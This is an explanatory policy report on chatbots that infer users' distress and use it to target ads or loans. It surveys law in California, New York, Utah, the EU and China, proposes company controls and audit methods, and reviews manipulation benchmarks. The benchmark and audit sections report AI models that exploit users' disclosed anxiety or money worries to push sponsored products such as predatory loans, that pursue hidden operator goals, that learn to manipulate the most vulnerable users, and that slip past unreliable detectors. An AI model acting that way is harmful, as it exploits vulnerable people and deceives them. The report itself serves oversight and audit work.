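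California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm that includes referring people to crisis services. They must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might be misled. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law has no rules on loan offers. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual losses.

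New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, refer users to crisis services, and remind them regularly that they are not talking to a human. The law defines a companion partly by whether the system asks unprompted questions about emotions, so a general chatbot that only answers its user may not qualify. JCOTS thinks policymakers should not distinguish companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the same technology and design.

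Utah has the law most directly relevant to advertising. Since May 2025, it has barred suppliers of mental health chatbots from using what a person types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, except to promote the chatbot itself. The law covers chatbots that people would reasonably take to be offering therapy, so it probably doesn't apply to a general assistant, even when someone discusses their debts with it at length.

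State privacy laws are less consistent. California's Consumer Privacy Act expressly counts inferences about a person's psychological trends as personal information, so the tenant could ask a company covered by the law for a profile containing the anxiety score. The law's definition of biometric information includes keystroke rhythms, but only when a business uses them, or intends to use them, to establish identity. Typing rhythm used only to estimate mood probably falls outside that definition. Illinois' biometric privacy law covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of eyes, hands and faces, but not typing.

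Laws on algorithmic pricing would matter if the anxiety score changed the price. Since November 2025, New York has required many sellers to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The law exempts financial institutions, so a seller would have to disclose that the price of a planner was personalised, but a lender might not have to disclose that an interest rate was. The required sentence does not identify the data used.

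### When the law requires detection

Some of these laws call for companies to detect users' distress, while others discourage or restrict it. New York requires AI companion companies to look for signs of despair, and California's crisis protocol works only if the system detects when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. But the AI Act treats emotion recognition as intrusive, and the GDPR restricts the health data that crisis detection produces.

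China has gone furthest towards requiring emotion detection. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and step in if they found extreme emotions or addiction. A person would have to take over the conversation if a user explicitly mentioned suicide. Users would get a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Providers could not obstruct users who tried to leave, or use emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions. Any rules now in force may differ from the draft, since regulators often revise drafts before adopting them.

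Dependence usually shows only over time, so the duty to protect people from unhealthy attachment could lead providers to keep a long emotional record on every user. A company would need the same kind of record to exploit that attachment. The Chinese draft requires providers to protect privacy while they assess emotions, but the two aims are hard to combine.

A company can reduce the conflict by detecting less. Suicidal statements can usually be recognised from the words alone, so a chatbot can look for them without recording typing rhythm and without becoming an emotion recognition system under the AI Act. The company would still need a GDPR basis for handling health data, such as the user's explicit consent at sign-up, before any crisis. It can delete the result once the chatbot has offered help. Under California's law, operators must report each year from July 2027 how often they referred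 users to crisis services, but the reports may not identify anyone.

A duty to detect a crisis doesn't give a company permission to reuse the result for other purposes. Under the GDPR, a company that collects data for one purpose generally can't use it for an incompatible one, and selling loans is clearly incompatible with suicide prevention. Using the result to suppress ads falls somewhere between the two, because it protects the user but also marks them in the advertising system as someone to avoid.

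### The timed loan offer in two places

Suppose the tenant sees the labelled loan advertisement at 1:40 a.m. because a chatbot company's system has scored them as anxious. They are not at work, and nobody has told them about the score. The table compares an inference from their words with one from their typing rhythm.

| | EU, from words | EU, from typing rhythm | California, from words | California, from typing rhythm |
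|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on emotion recognition | None | The company must tell the tenant now; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | None | None |
| Ban on manipulation or unfairness | AI Act, if significant harm is likely; consumer law without that threshold | The same | FTC and state law, if the injury is substantial; a ban on abusive lending practices | The same |
| Data protection | A legal basis for profiling; explicit consent if the score is health data | The same, and probably consent to record the typing | The tenant can ask for the score; extra rights if it is health data | The same, with a risk of wiretapping claims |
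| Companion chatbot law | None that is specific | None that is specific | A crisis protocol, but no rule on loan offers | The same |

In the EU, the version based on typing rhythm is already unlawful because the company has not told the tenant about the system. A notice would fix that breach. The version based on words needs no such notice under the AI Act, but it could be challenged under the GDPR because the tenant doesn't know about the profiling, and under consumer law because the offer exploits their worry. It is less clear whether the AI Act's two bans apply to either version. The secrecy and the timing fit the Commission's account of manipulation, but the outcome would depend on how much harm the loan does and whether the tenant would have borrowed anyway.

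In California, the choice of signal matters much less. SB 243 covers the chatbot if it can sustain a relationship with the tenant, but the law does not regulate this advertisement. Californians' right to opt out of targeted advertising mostly concerns data from other companies' sites and apps, so it may not help when the chat and the advertisement are in the same product. The state's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover decisions to grant or refuse a loan but exclude advertising. Recording keystrokes carries an extra risk because people have used California's 1967 wiretapping law, with mixed results, to sue websites that let outside vendors capture what visitors typed.

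The strongest case in California would probably be against an abusive lending practice. If internal documents or tests showed that the system targeted people who were too worried to compare costs, a regulator could argue that the companies took unreasonable advantage of them. Without that evidence, the regulator could show only that a customer clicked on a labelled advertisement for a legal product.

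### Is existing law enough?

One view is that regulators need investigators and access to companies' systems more than they need new statutes. Its supporters can point out that the most useful laws here are old and general. European consumer law applies however a trader learned of a person's misfortune, and the FTC's unfairness test would apply equally to a salesman who read people's diaries. General rules also adapt better than definitions. The AI Act's definition is limited to biometric data, so a company can avoid it by removing a backspace count from the data it analyses. Budapest Bank was fined even without a rule on emotions.

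The opposing view is that text-based inference is a real gap in the AI Act. The EU justifies its rules partly by the weak science of emotion recognition, which is a reasonable ground for being strict about mouse movements and typing patterns. But commercial targeting becomes more dangerous as the inference improves, and in everyday life words have proved a better guide to feelings than either of these. The Act therefore requires a notice for the weaker signals but not for text. Without a notice, the tenant has no reason to complain, and the consumer authority may never hear of the practice.

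If the definition were extended to text, nearly every capable chatbot might have to announce that it recognises emotions, because they all respond to the tone of a message. People would soon ignore the announcement, as they ignore cookie banners. The high-risk duties could also apply to a small charity's debt-advice bot because it answers worried people gently. These are strong objections to regulating all inference from text, but weaker objections to regulating its use in advertising.

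JCOTS recommends that legislators target design features rather than content, and require enough transparency for outsiders to check what companies do. Utah's advertising rule for mental health chatbots already takes the first approach. An investigator there only has to prove that the company used what the person typed to choose or shape an advertisement, and doesn't have to show that the system inferred anxiety, that the signal was biometric or that the loan caused serious harm. If the same rule applied to every chatbot, it would also stop a plumber's advertisement from appearing under a question about a burst pipe. A legislature that wanted to allow that advertisement but ban the timed loan offer would have to distinguish the subject of a conversation from the state of the person having it. This would be hard to enforce, because an optimiser choosing advertisements by subject can start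 responding to the person's state without anyone noticing.

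## Setting controls and auditing them

A company that wants to keep its optimiser from targeting distressed users needs limits on the product and a way to check that they hold. The limits are easier to set early, because removing a score once other systems depend on it can break those systems.

### Six controls, in order

The team should first decide whether it needs to infer anything. If the reply depends on whether the tenant wants to draft a message to the landlord now or in the morning, the chatbot can ask. The answer is more useful than an anxiety score, and there is no label to get wrong. But asking takes up a turn of the conversation, and someone in distress may not feel like answering. The best argument for detecting a crisis is that asking fails with people who hide one. Questions can also be misused. "Are you worried about money?" is a kind question when it leads to debt advice,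 but a company can also use it to sell a loan.

If the team still needs inference, it should write down a purpose specific enough that a violation would be clear, such as "The score may change the tone and length of a reply, and may trigger a referral to free advice." This stops other teams from reusing a feature built to comfort users for other purposes, though it also means that even beneficial new uses need a fresh decision. The control fails when the purpose is as loose as "to improve your experience", which could cover a loan advertisement. In *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, Snyder, privacy counsel at the NAI, an advertising trade body, criticises similar vagueness in the advertising exclusions OpenAI had in June 2026, which relied on loosely defined terms such as "sensitive user journeys".

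Next, the team can keep the inferred state within the session and delete it when the conversation ends, so the company never builds an emotional history of the tenant. The chatbot then can't connect a job loss on Monday with a worrying question on Saturday, so safety notes about suicide risk need their own exception and expiry date. This control usually fails because a copy of the score survives in error logs or analytics, or as a sentence in the chatbot's memory.

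The fourth control keeps the inferred emotional state out of the systems that handle advertising, pricing and retention. A lender's ad bid then can't rise because of the emotion score, and the company gives up any sales that depended on it. Suppressing ads for distressed users complicates this, because it requires some signal of distress. The safest design makes that decision before any auction starts and sends the advertising system no request from a blocked conversation, because a request marked "sensitive" would include the label that the control is meant to withhold.

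Users should also be able to see the inferred state, correct it and switch the inference off. Corrections keep errors from persisting, and the switch lets people opt out. But someone who finds "anxious about money, 0.8" in their settings may be upset, and each correction gives the company a better label. The switch fails if it hides the label without stopping the inference, or if people can't find it. In screenshots from May 2026, Snyder found a link explaining personalisation under a Volkswagen advertisement in ChatGPT but not under one for Hilton.

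Users have some defences of their own. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes software that flags manipulative patterns during a conversation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested requests that users can make to avoid sponsored recommendations. The most effective reduced the rate of such recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. These defences mostly help people who already suspect a problem.

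Finally, the people who judge whether the support works should have no bonus or budget that depends on minutes of use, renewals or advertising sales. Otherwise they may count 40 minutes of conversation every night as a success. The company has to pay for extra staff, and it has to accept slower launches because the reviewers need the power to stop them. This control fails without anyone noticing when the reviewers report to the executive responsible for revenue, or when they see only ratings and return visits.

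### Why deleting the emotion field is not enough

Suppose the company deletes the field that holds "anxious about money, 0.8". Let X be the text of the conversation, S the score that a classifier calculated from it, and Y whether the user accepts an offer. Since S contains nothing that was not already in X,

P(Y | X, S) = P(Y | X)

If an emotion score is computed only from text, an optimiser that reads the same text and has enough data can predict just as well without the score field. Deleting the field helps more if the score also used typing rhythm and the optimiser can't access that.

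*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can treat people differently without any such field. In the study, 23 models acted as flight-booking assistants under instructions that favoured sponsored airlines. In one experiment, the user's request hinted at wealth or hardship but gave no income. Gemini 3 Pro recommended a much more expensive sponsored flight to 74% of the apparently privileged users and 27% of the apparently disadvantaged ones. The inference protected poorer users here, but a different objective could reverse the pattern. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that models trained to win good feedback can learn to manipulate the users most open to manipulation while behaving well with others.

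Rules about stored data have the same weakness. In *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a Center for Digital Democracy report on marketing to children, Kopp (2026) points out that a system can classify someone, act on the result and discard it without creating a lasting record.

A stronger control limits what the optimiser can read. Snyder recommends using the least specific signal that keeps an advertisement relevant, which for the tenant might be "housing costs" instead of the whole message. Advertisements would become somewhat less relevant, and a narrow subject such as "overdue rent" would still reveal a good deal about the person's state. The company therefore also has to check the results, by comparing loan advertisements with distress scores as described earlier. It can calculate the scores outside the product for a sample of conversations, then delete the scores.

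### An outside audit with paired conversations

An outsider can test for the same pattern by writing pairs of conversations that differ in one sentence. In one version the user writes, "I'm $200 short for Friday's rent and I feel sick about it." In the other, the user is also $200 short but fairly calm. The shortfall has to appear in both, because someone who needs $200 has more use for a loan than someone who doesn't. The topic has to match too, since Poungpeth and colleagues found that chatbots use different persuasive techniques in conversations about mental health.

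People who might be harmed can help choose the scenarios to audit. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop where participants considered how chatbots with advertising could harm queer users. Their examples included casino promotions for people who disclose gambling problems and predatory financial products for people who discuss debt. An auditor could write test pairs for both.

The auditor runs both versions at the same hour from fresh accounts, assigns the accounts at random, and never clicks on an advertisement, because a click could teach the optimiser something. Each conversation ends with "thanks, going to bed". The auditor then compares four things:

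- **Offers:** how often a commercial offer appears, and for what.
- **Prices:** what the same product costs in each version.
- **Wording:** whether the text uses the person's worry as a reason to buy, as judged by readers who don't know what the user wrote.
- **Exit messages:** whether the chatbot says goodnight or tries to prolong the conversation.

AI agents can run thousands of these conversations. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) argues that an agent's biases cancel out when results are compared within the same persona. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which used simulated accounts to audit TikTok's advertising to minors, notes that outside audits can check the compliance reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires.

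The closest existing model is a test of 15 language models by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They first found which of two options each model recommended, then told it to promote the other one. Some customers wrote that they felt too anxious to think straight or that money was extremely tight. Matched customers wrote the opposite. The effect of the disclosure is

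τ = (E₁ᵥ − E₀ᵥ) − (E₁꜀ − E₀꜀)

where E is the share of replies that use the customer's disclosure as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option. The subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the hidden goal, v means the vulnerable customer and c the matched one. Subtracting the results without a goal removes any difference that was there before the company asked for anything.

In nine open models, distress raised this kind of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points and money worries by 10.4. One model recommended a $150 voucher over a $420 refund "considering how tight things are right now". But GPT-5.4-mini exploited money worries less often than financial security, and GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pursued the hidden goal, so developers can evidently prevent much of this behaviour. An auditor of a live product can't switch off the company's goal, so they have to rely on the simple difference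 between the two versions.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 pairs and finds commercial offers in 12% of the distressed conversations and 8% of the neutral ones.

| | Offer in the neutral version | No offer in the neutral version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer in the distressed version | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| No offer in the distressed version | 30 | 850 | 880 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

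The difference of 4 percentage points comes entirely from the 100 pairs in which only one version received an offer. If b is 70, c is 30 and n is 1,000, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √98.4 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0099

The 95% interval for the 4-point difference is 2.1 to 5.9 points. If only 10 pairs had received offers in both versions, the same totals would give an interval of 1.4 to 6.6, so the auditor needs to record the results for each pair and not just the two overall percentages.

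The interval is too narrow if the auditor wrote only 50 scripts and ran each one 20 times. If results from the same script have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the interval widens to between 0.7 and 7.3 points. Adding new scripts would narrow it more than rerunning the same ones.

If the auditor randomised properly, this is good evidence that the product made more offers when these scripts expressed distress, but it is not evidence that the company stores an emotion label or intended the result. The words "feel sick" might have triggered pharmacy advertisements, for example, and the auditor could check this by varying the phrasing and sorting the offers by product. The audit also does not measure how often this happens to real users, whether they buy anything, or whether the purchases harm them.

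The direction of the difference is still informative, because a company that withholds advertisements from vulnerable users, as OpenAI says it does, should produce a difference of zero or below. Even a difference of zero would not be conclusive, since offers of meal kits could fall by 3 points while offers of loans rose by 3.

The auditor should publish the exact messages, dates and account settings. *Just Ask for a Table*, which began as a re-examination of the study by Wu and colleagues, found that reproducing a published rate from the paper alone is harder than one might expect.

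### An inside audit

An auditor with access to the company's systems can test whether they use the stored anxiety score by changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 on a set of test accounts while keeping every message the same. If the advertisements, prices or retention offers change, the systems that choose them are using the score. If they change only when the messages do, the optimiser is probably learning from the text. Access logs show which programs read the score, but a program that copies it into another database appears only once, however many teams use the copy.

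To measure the effect on people, the company can randomly select a group of users whose advertisements depend only on a broad subject. It could then compare, for example, 100,000 distressed users in this group with 100,000 distressed users outside it.

| Advertisements chosen by | Purchases | Refunds | Refunds as a share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual optimiser | 1,200 | 96 | 8% |
| Broad subject only | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
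| Difference | 200 | 56 | 28% |

The usual optimiser produced 200 extra purchases and 56 extra refunds, so refunds cancelled more than a quarter of the additional sales, even though a refund rate of 8% might not alarm anybody. Loans rarely come with refunds, so a lender would have to compare missed payments and complaints instead, and keep the groups separate until payments fall due.

Users may not complain about a tactic that works on them, as the companion app experiment suggested. The company could therefore also ask a random sample of users from both groups, a week later, whether they would make the same purchase again.

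### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks give every model the same test, so they are cheaper than auditing each product. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of behaviour, including flattery, favouring the developer's own brand and trying to keep the user attached. Such behaviour appeared in 48% of replies from 14 models, all now old. Attempts at user retention appeared in 77% of the relevant tests and flattery in 13%. The prompts were adversarial, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The researchers also couldn't test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, where a commercial goal would normally be.

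HumaneBench, from a Silicon Valley group called Building Humane Technology, tests how models respond to such instructions. It gave 15 models 800 prompts about subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*. Most models behaved safely by default, Rumage (2025) reports in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* But according to ForkLog, 67% became harmful after a simple instruction to disregard people's interests, and only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave safely. A model's good score is therefore weak evidence of how a product will behave when its operator has written different instructions.

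The experiments by Wu and colleagues come closer to commercial use. When they had to choose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. GPT-5.1 recommended sponsored services that were likely to harm the user, such as predatory lenders, in 71% of tests.

Newer benchmarks use longer conversations. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 four-turn scenarios, including consumer advice and emotional support, and scored 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10 each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so manipulation does not have to increase with ability. Simulated users gave in more often when the scores were higher, but this is weak evidence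 about people because versions of GPT-4o played both the user and the judge.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* covers ten models and 48,540 simulated conversations. In emotional conversations, the models avoided soliciting further engagement only 1.7% of the time. That figure depends on how solicitation is defined, since a judge might count a useful offer to draft the tenant's message, and several of the definitions are still under review. MIT Media Lab describes the scores as results of stress tests, not estimates of ordinary behaviour. *CoMPASS* tests whether a chatbot goes along with a simulated user's attachment as it grows a little in each of up to 12 turns.

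Most of these benchmarks use language models as judges, and *CompanionBench* (2026) warns that a single judge can distort the rankings by favouring models from its own family. Using judges from several companies reduces this problem, but the scores still don't measure influence on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people, in which how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Earlier detectors also failed to track belief change in the PUPPET data. A benchmark can help a company reject a bad model, but the company still has to test its finished product on people.

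### Why software misses rare manipulation

A regulator who used language models to screen millions of conversations for manipulation would probably miss many cases and wrongly flag many harmless replies. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested such detection under easy conditions, using replies built to openly display one of ten hidden intentions, such as commercial or emotional manipulation. When told which kind to look for, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Without that hint, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. OpenAI's o3 missed 52%, while Claude Opus 4 flagged 66% of the harmless replies. The newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative replies.

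Even GPT-4.1's better result is of little use when manipulation is rare. If 1% of replies are manipulative, the share of flags that are right is

(0.88 × 0.01) / (0.88 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

Investigators would have to read about 12 flagged replies to find one real case. Jiang and colleagues did better with small models trained to recognise when a sales pitch exploits a disclosure. These detectors were right 79% of the time from the reply alone, compared with at most 62% for general models used as judges. But when the assistant had instructions to hide its goal, the detectors could barely tell whether the push came from the operator or from the assistant itself.

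Srivastav and colleagues suggest auditing whole populations of conversations as one alternative. These audits can work with an imperfect detector because they compare rates, so the detector doesn't have to be right about each reply. Suppose 3% of replies to distressed users are manipulative, compared with 1% of replies to everyone else. A detector with GPT-4.1's error rates would flag 12.3% of replies to distressed users and 10.8% of the others. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to about 1.6, but a large sample would still reveal it.

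This comparison only works if the detector makes errors at the same rate in both groups, which is doubtful. Jiang and colleagues' detectors missed more exploitation in replies to vulnerable customers, perhaps because comforting someone and exploiting them use many of the same words. If a detector wrongly flagged 12% of harmless replies to distressed users and 10% of harmless replies to other users, it would produce a gap of 2 percentage points where none existed. Human readers should check a sample from each group before anyone relies on the comparison.

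### Who should have the power to check

A company has little reason to publish an internal audit if the result is bad, but independent access would let an outsider run the same audit. The main objection is privacy, since users did not write to the chatbot for an auditor to read their messages. The auditor could instead send queries for the company to run on its own computers and receive only totals. The company would then control the data, so the auditor should create test accounts in advance and check that they appear in the results. Companies also object that access exposes trade secrets, which is a reasonable argument for confidentiality but a weak one for refusing any inspection.

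Jiang and colleagues propose that platforms require businesses to register the commercial goals they give their chatbots. An investigator could then look up a goal that no detector can reliably infer. The register wouldn't include anything an optimiser had learned by itself, and a business intending to deceive customers might leave its goal out.

A duty of loyalty would go further and require companies to put users' interests ahead of their own in some matters. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies entrusted with sensitive information should owe users duties similar to those doctors and lawyers owe their clients. A platform with such a duty could hardly let a lender pay more to reach the tenant because the tenant was frightened, however the platform detected the fear. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests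 can conflict with those of users. A broad duty could also make a company too cautious to offer a $120 loan that would have prevented an eviction. A narrower duty not to profit from a user's impaired judgement avoids some of this difficulty, but a court would still have to decide when judgement was impaired.

Banning certain data flows is more precise. A law could forbid companies to send an inferred emotional state to systems that choose advertisements, prices or retention offers, and an inspector could check compliance by changing the inferred state on test accounts. But an optimiser that reads the raw text would comply and could still target distressed people. Kopp therefore argues for limiting what AI systems may do to minors as well as what data they may hold. Srivastav and colleagues warn that bans on manipulative AI are hard to enforce while detection is so unreliable, which is a reason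 to base a ban on something easier to measure.

For example, a rule could require that loan advertisements appear no more often to distressed users than to calm ones who ask about the same subject. Auditors could test this with paired conversations, without defining manipulation or finding an emotion field. Lenders could still advertise to people who ask about loans. The company would have to measure distress to comply, which some users would resent. It could also evade the rule by treating "overdue rent" as a separate subject with hardly any calm users to compare, so the regulator would need to define the subjects.
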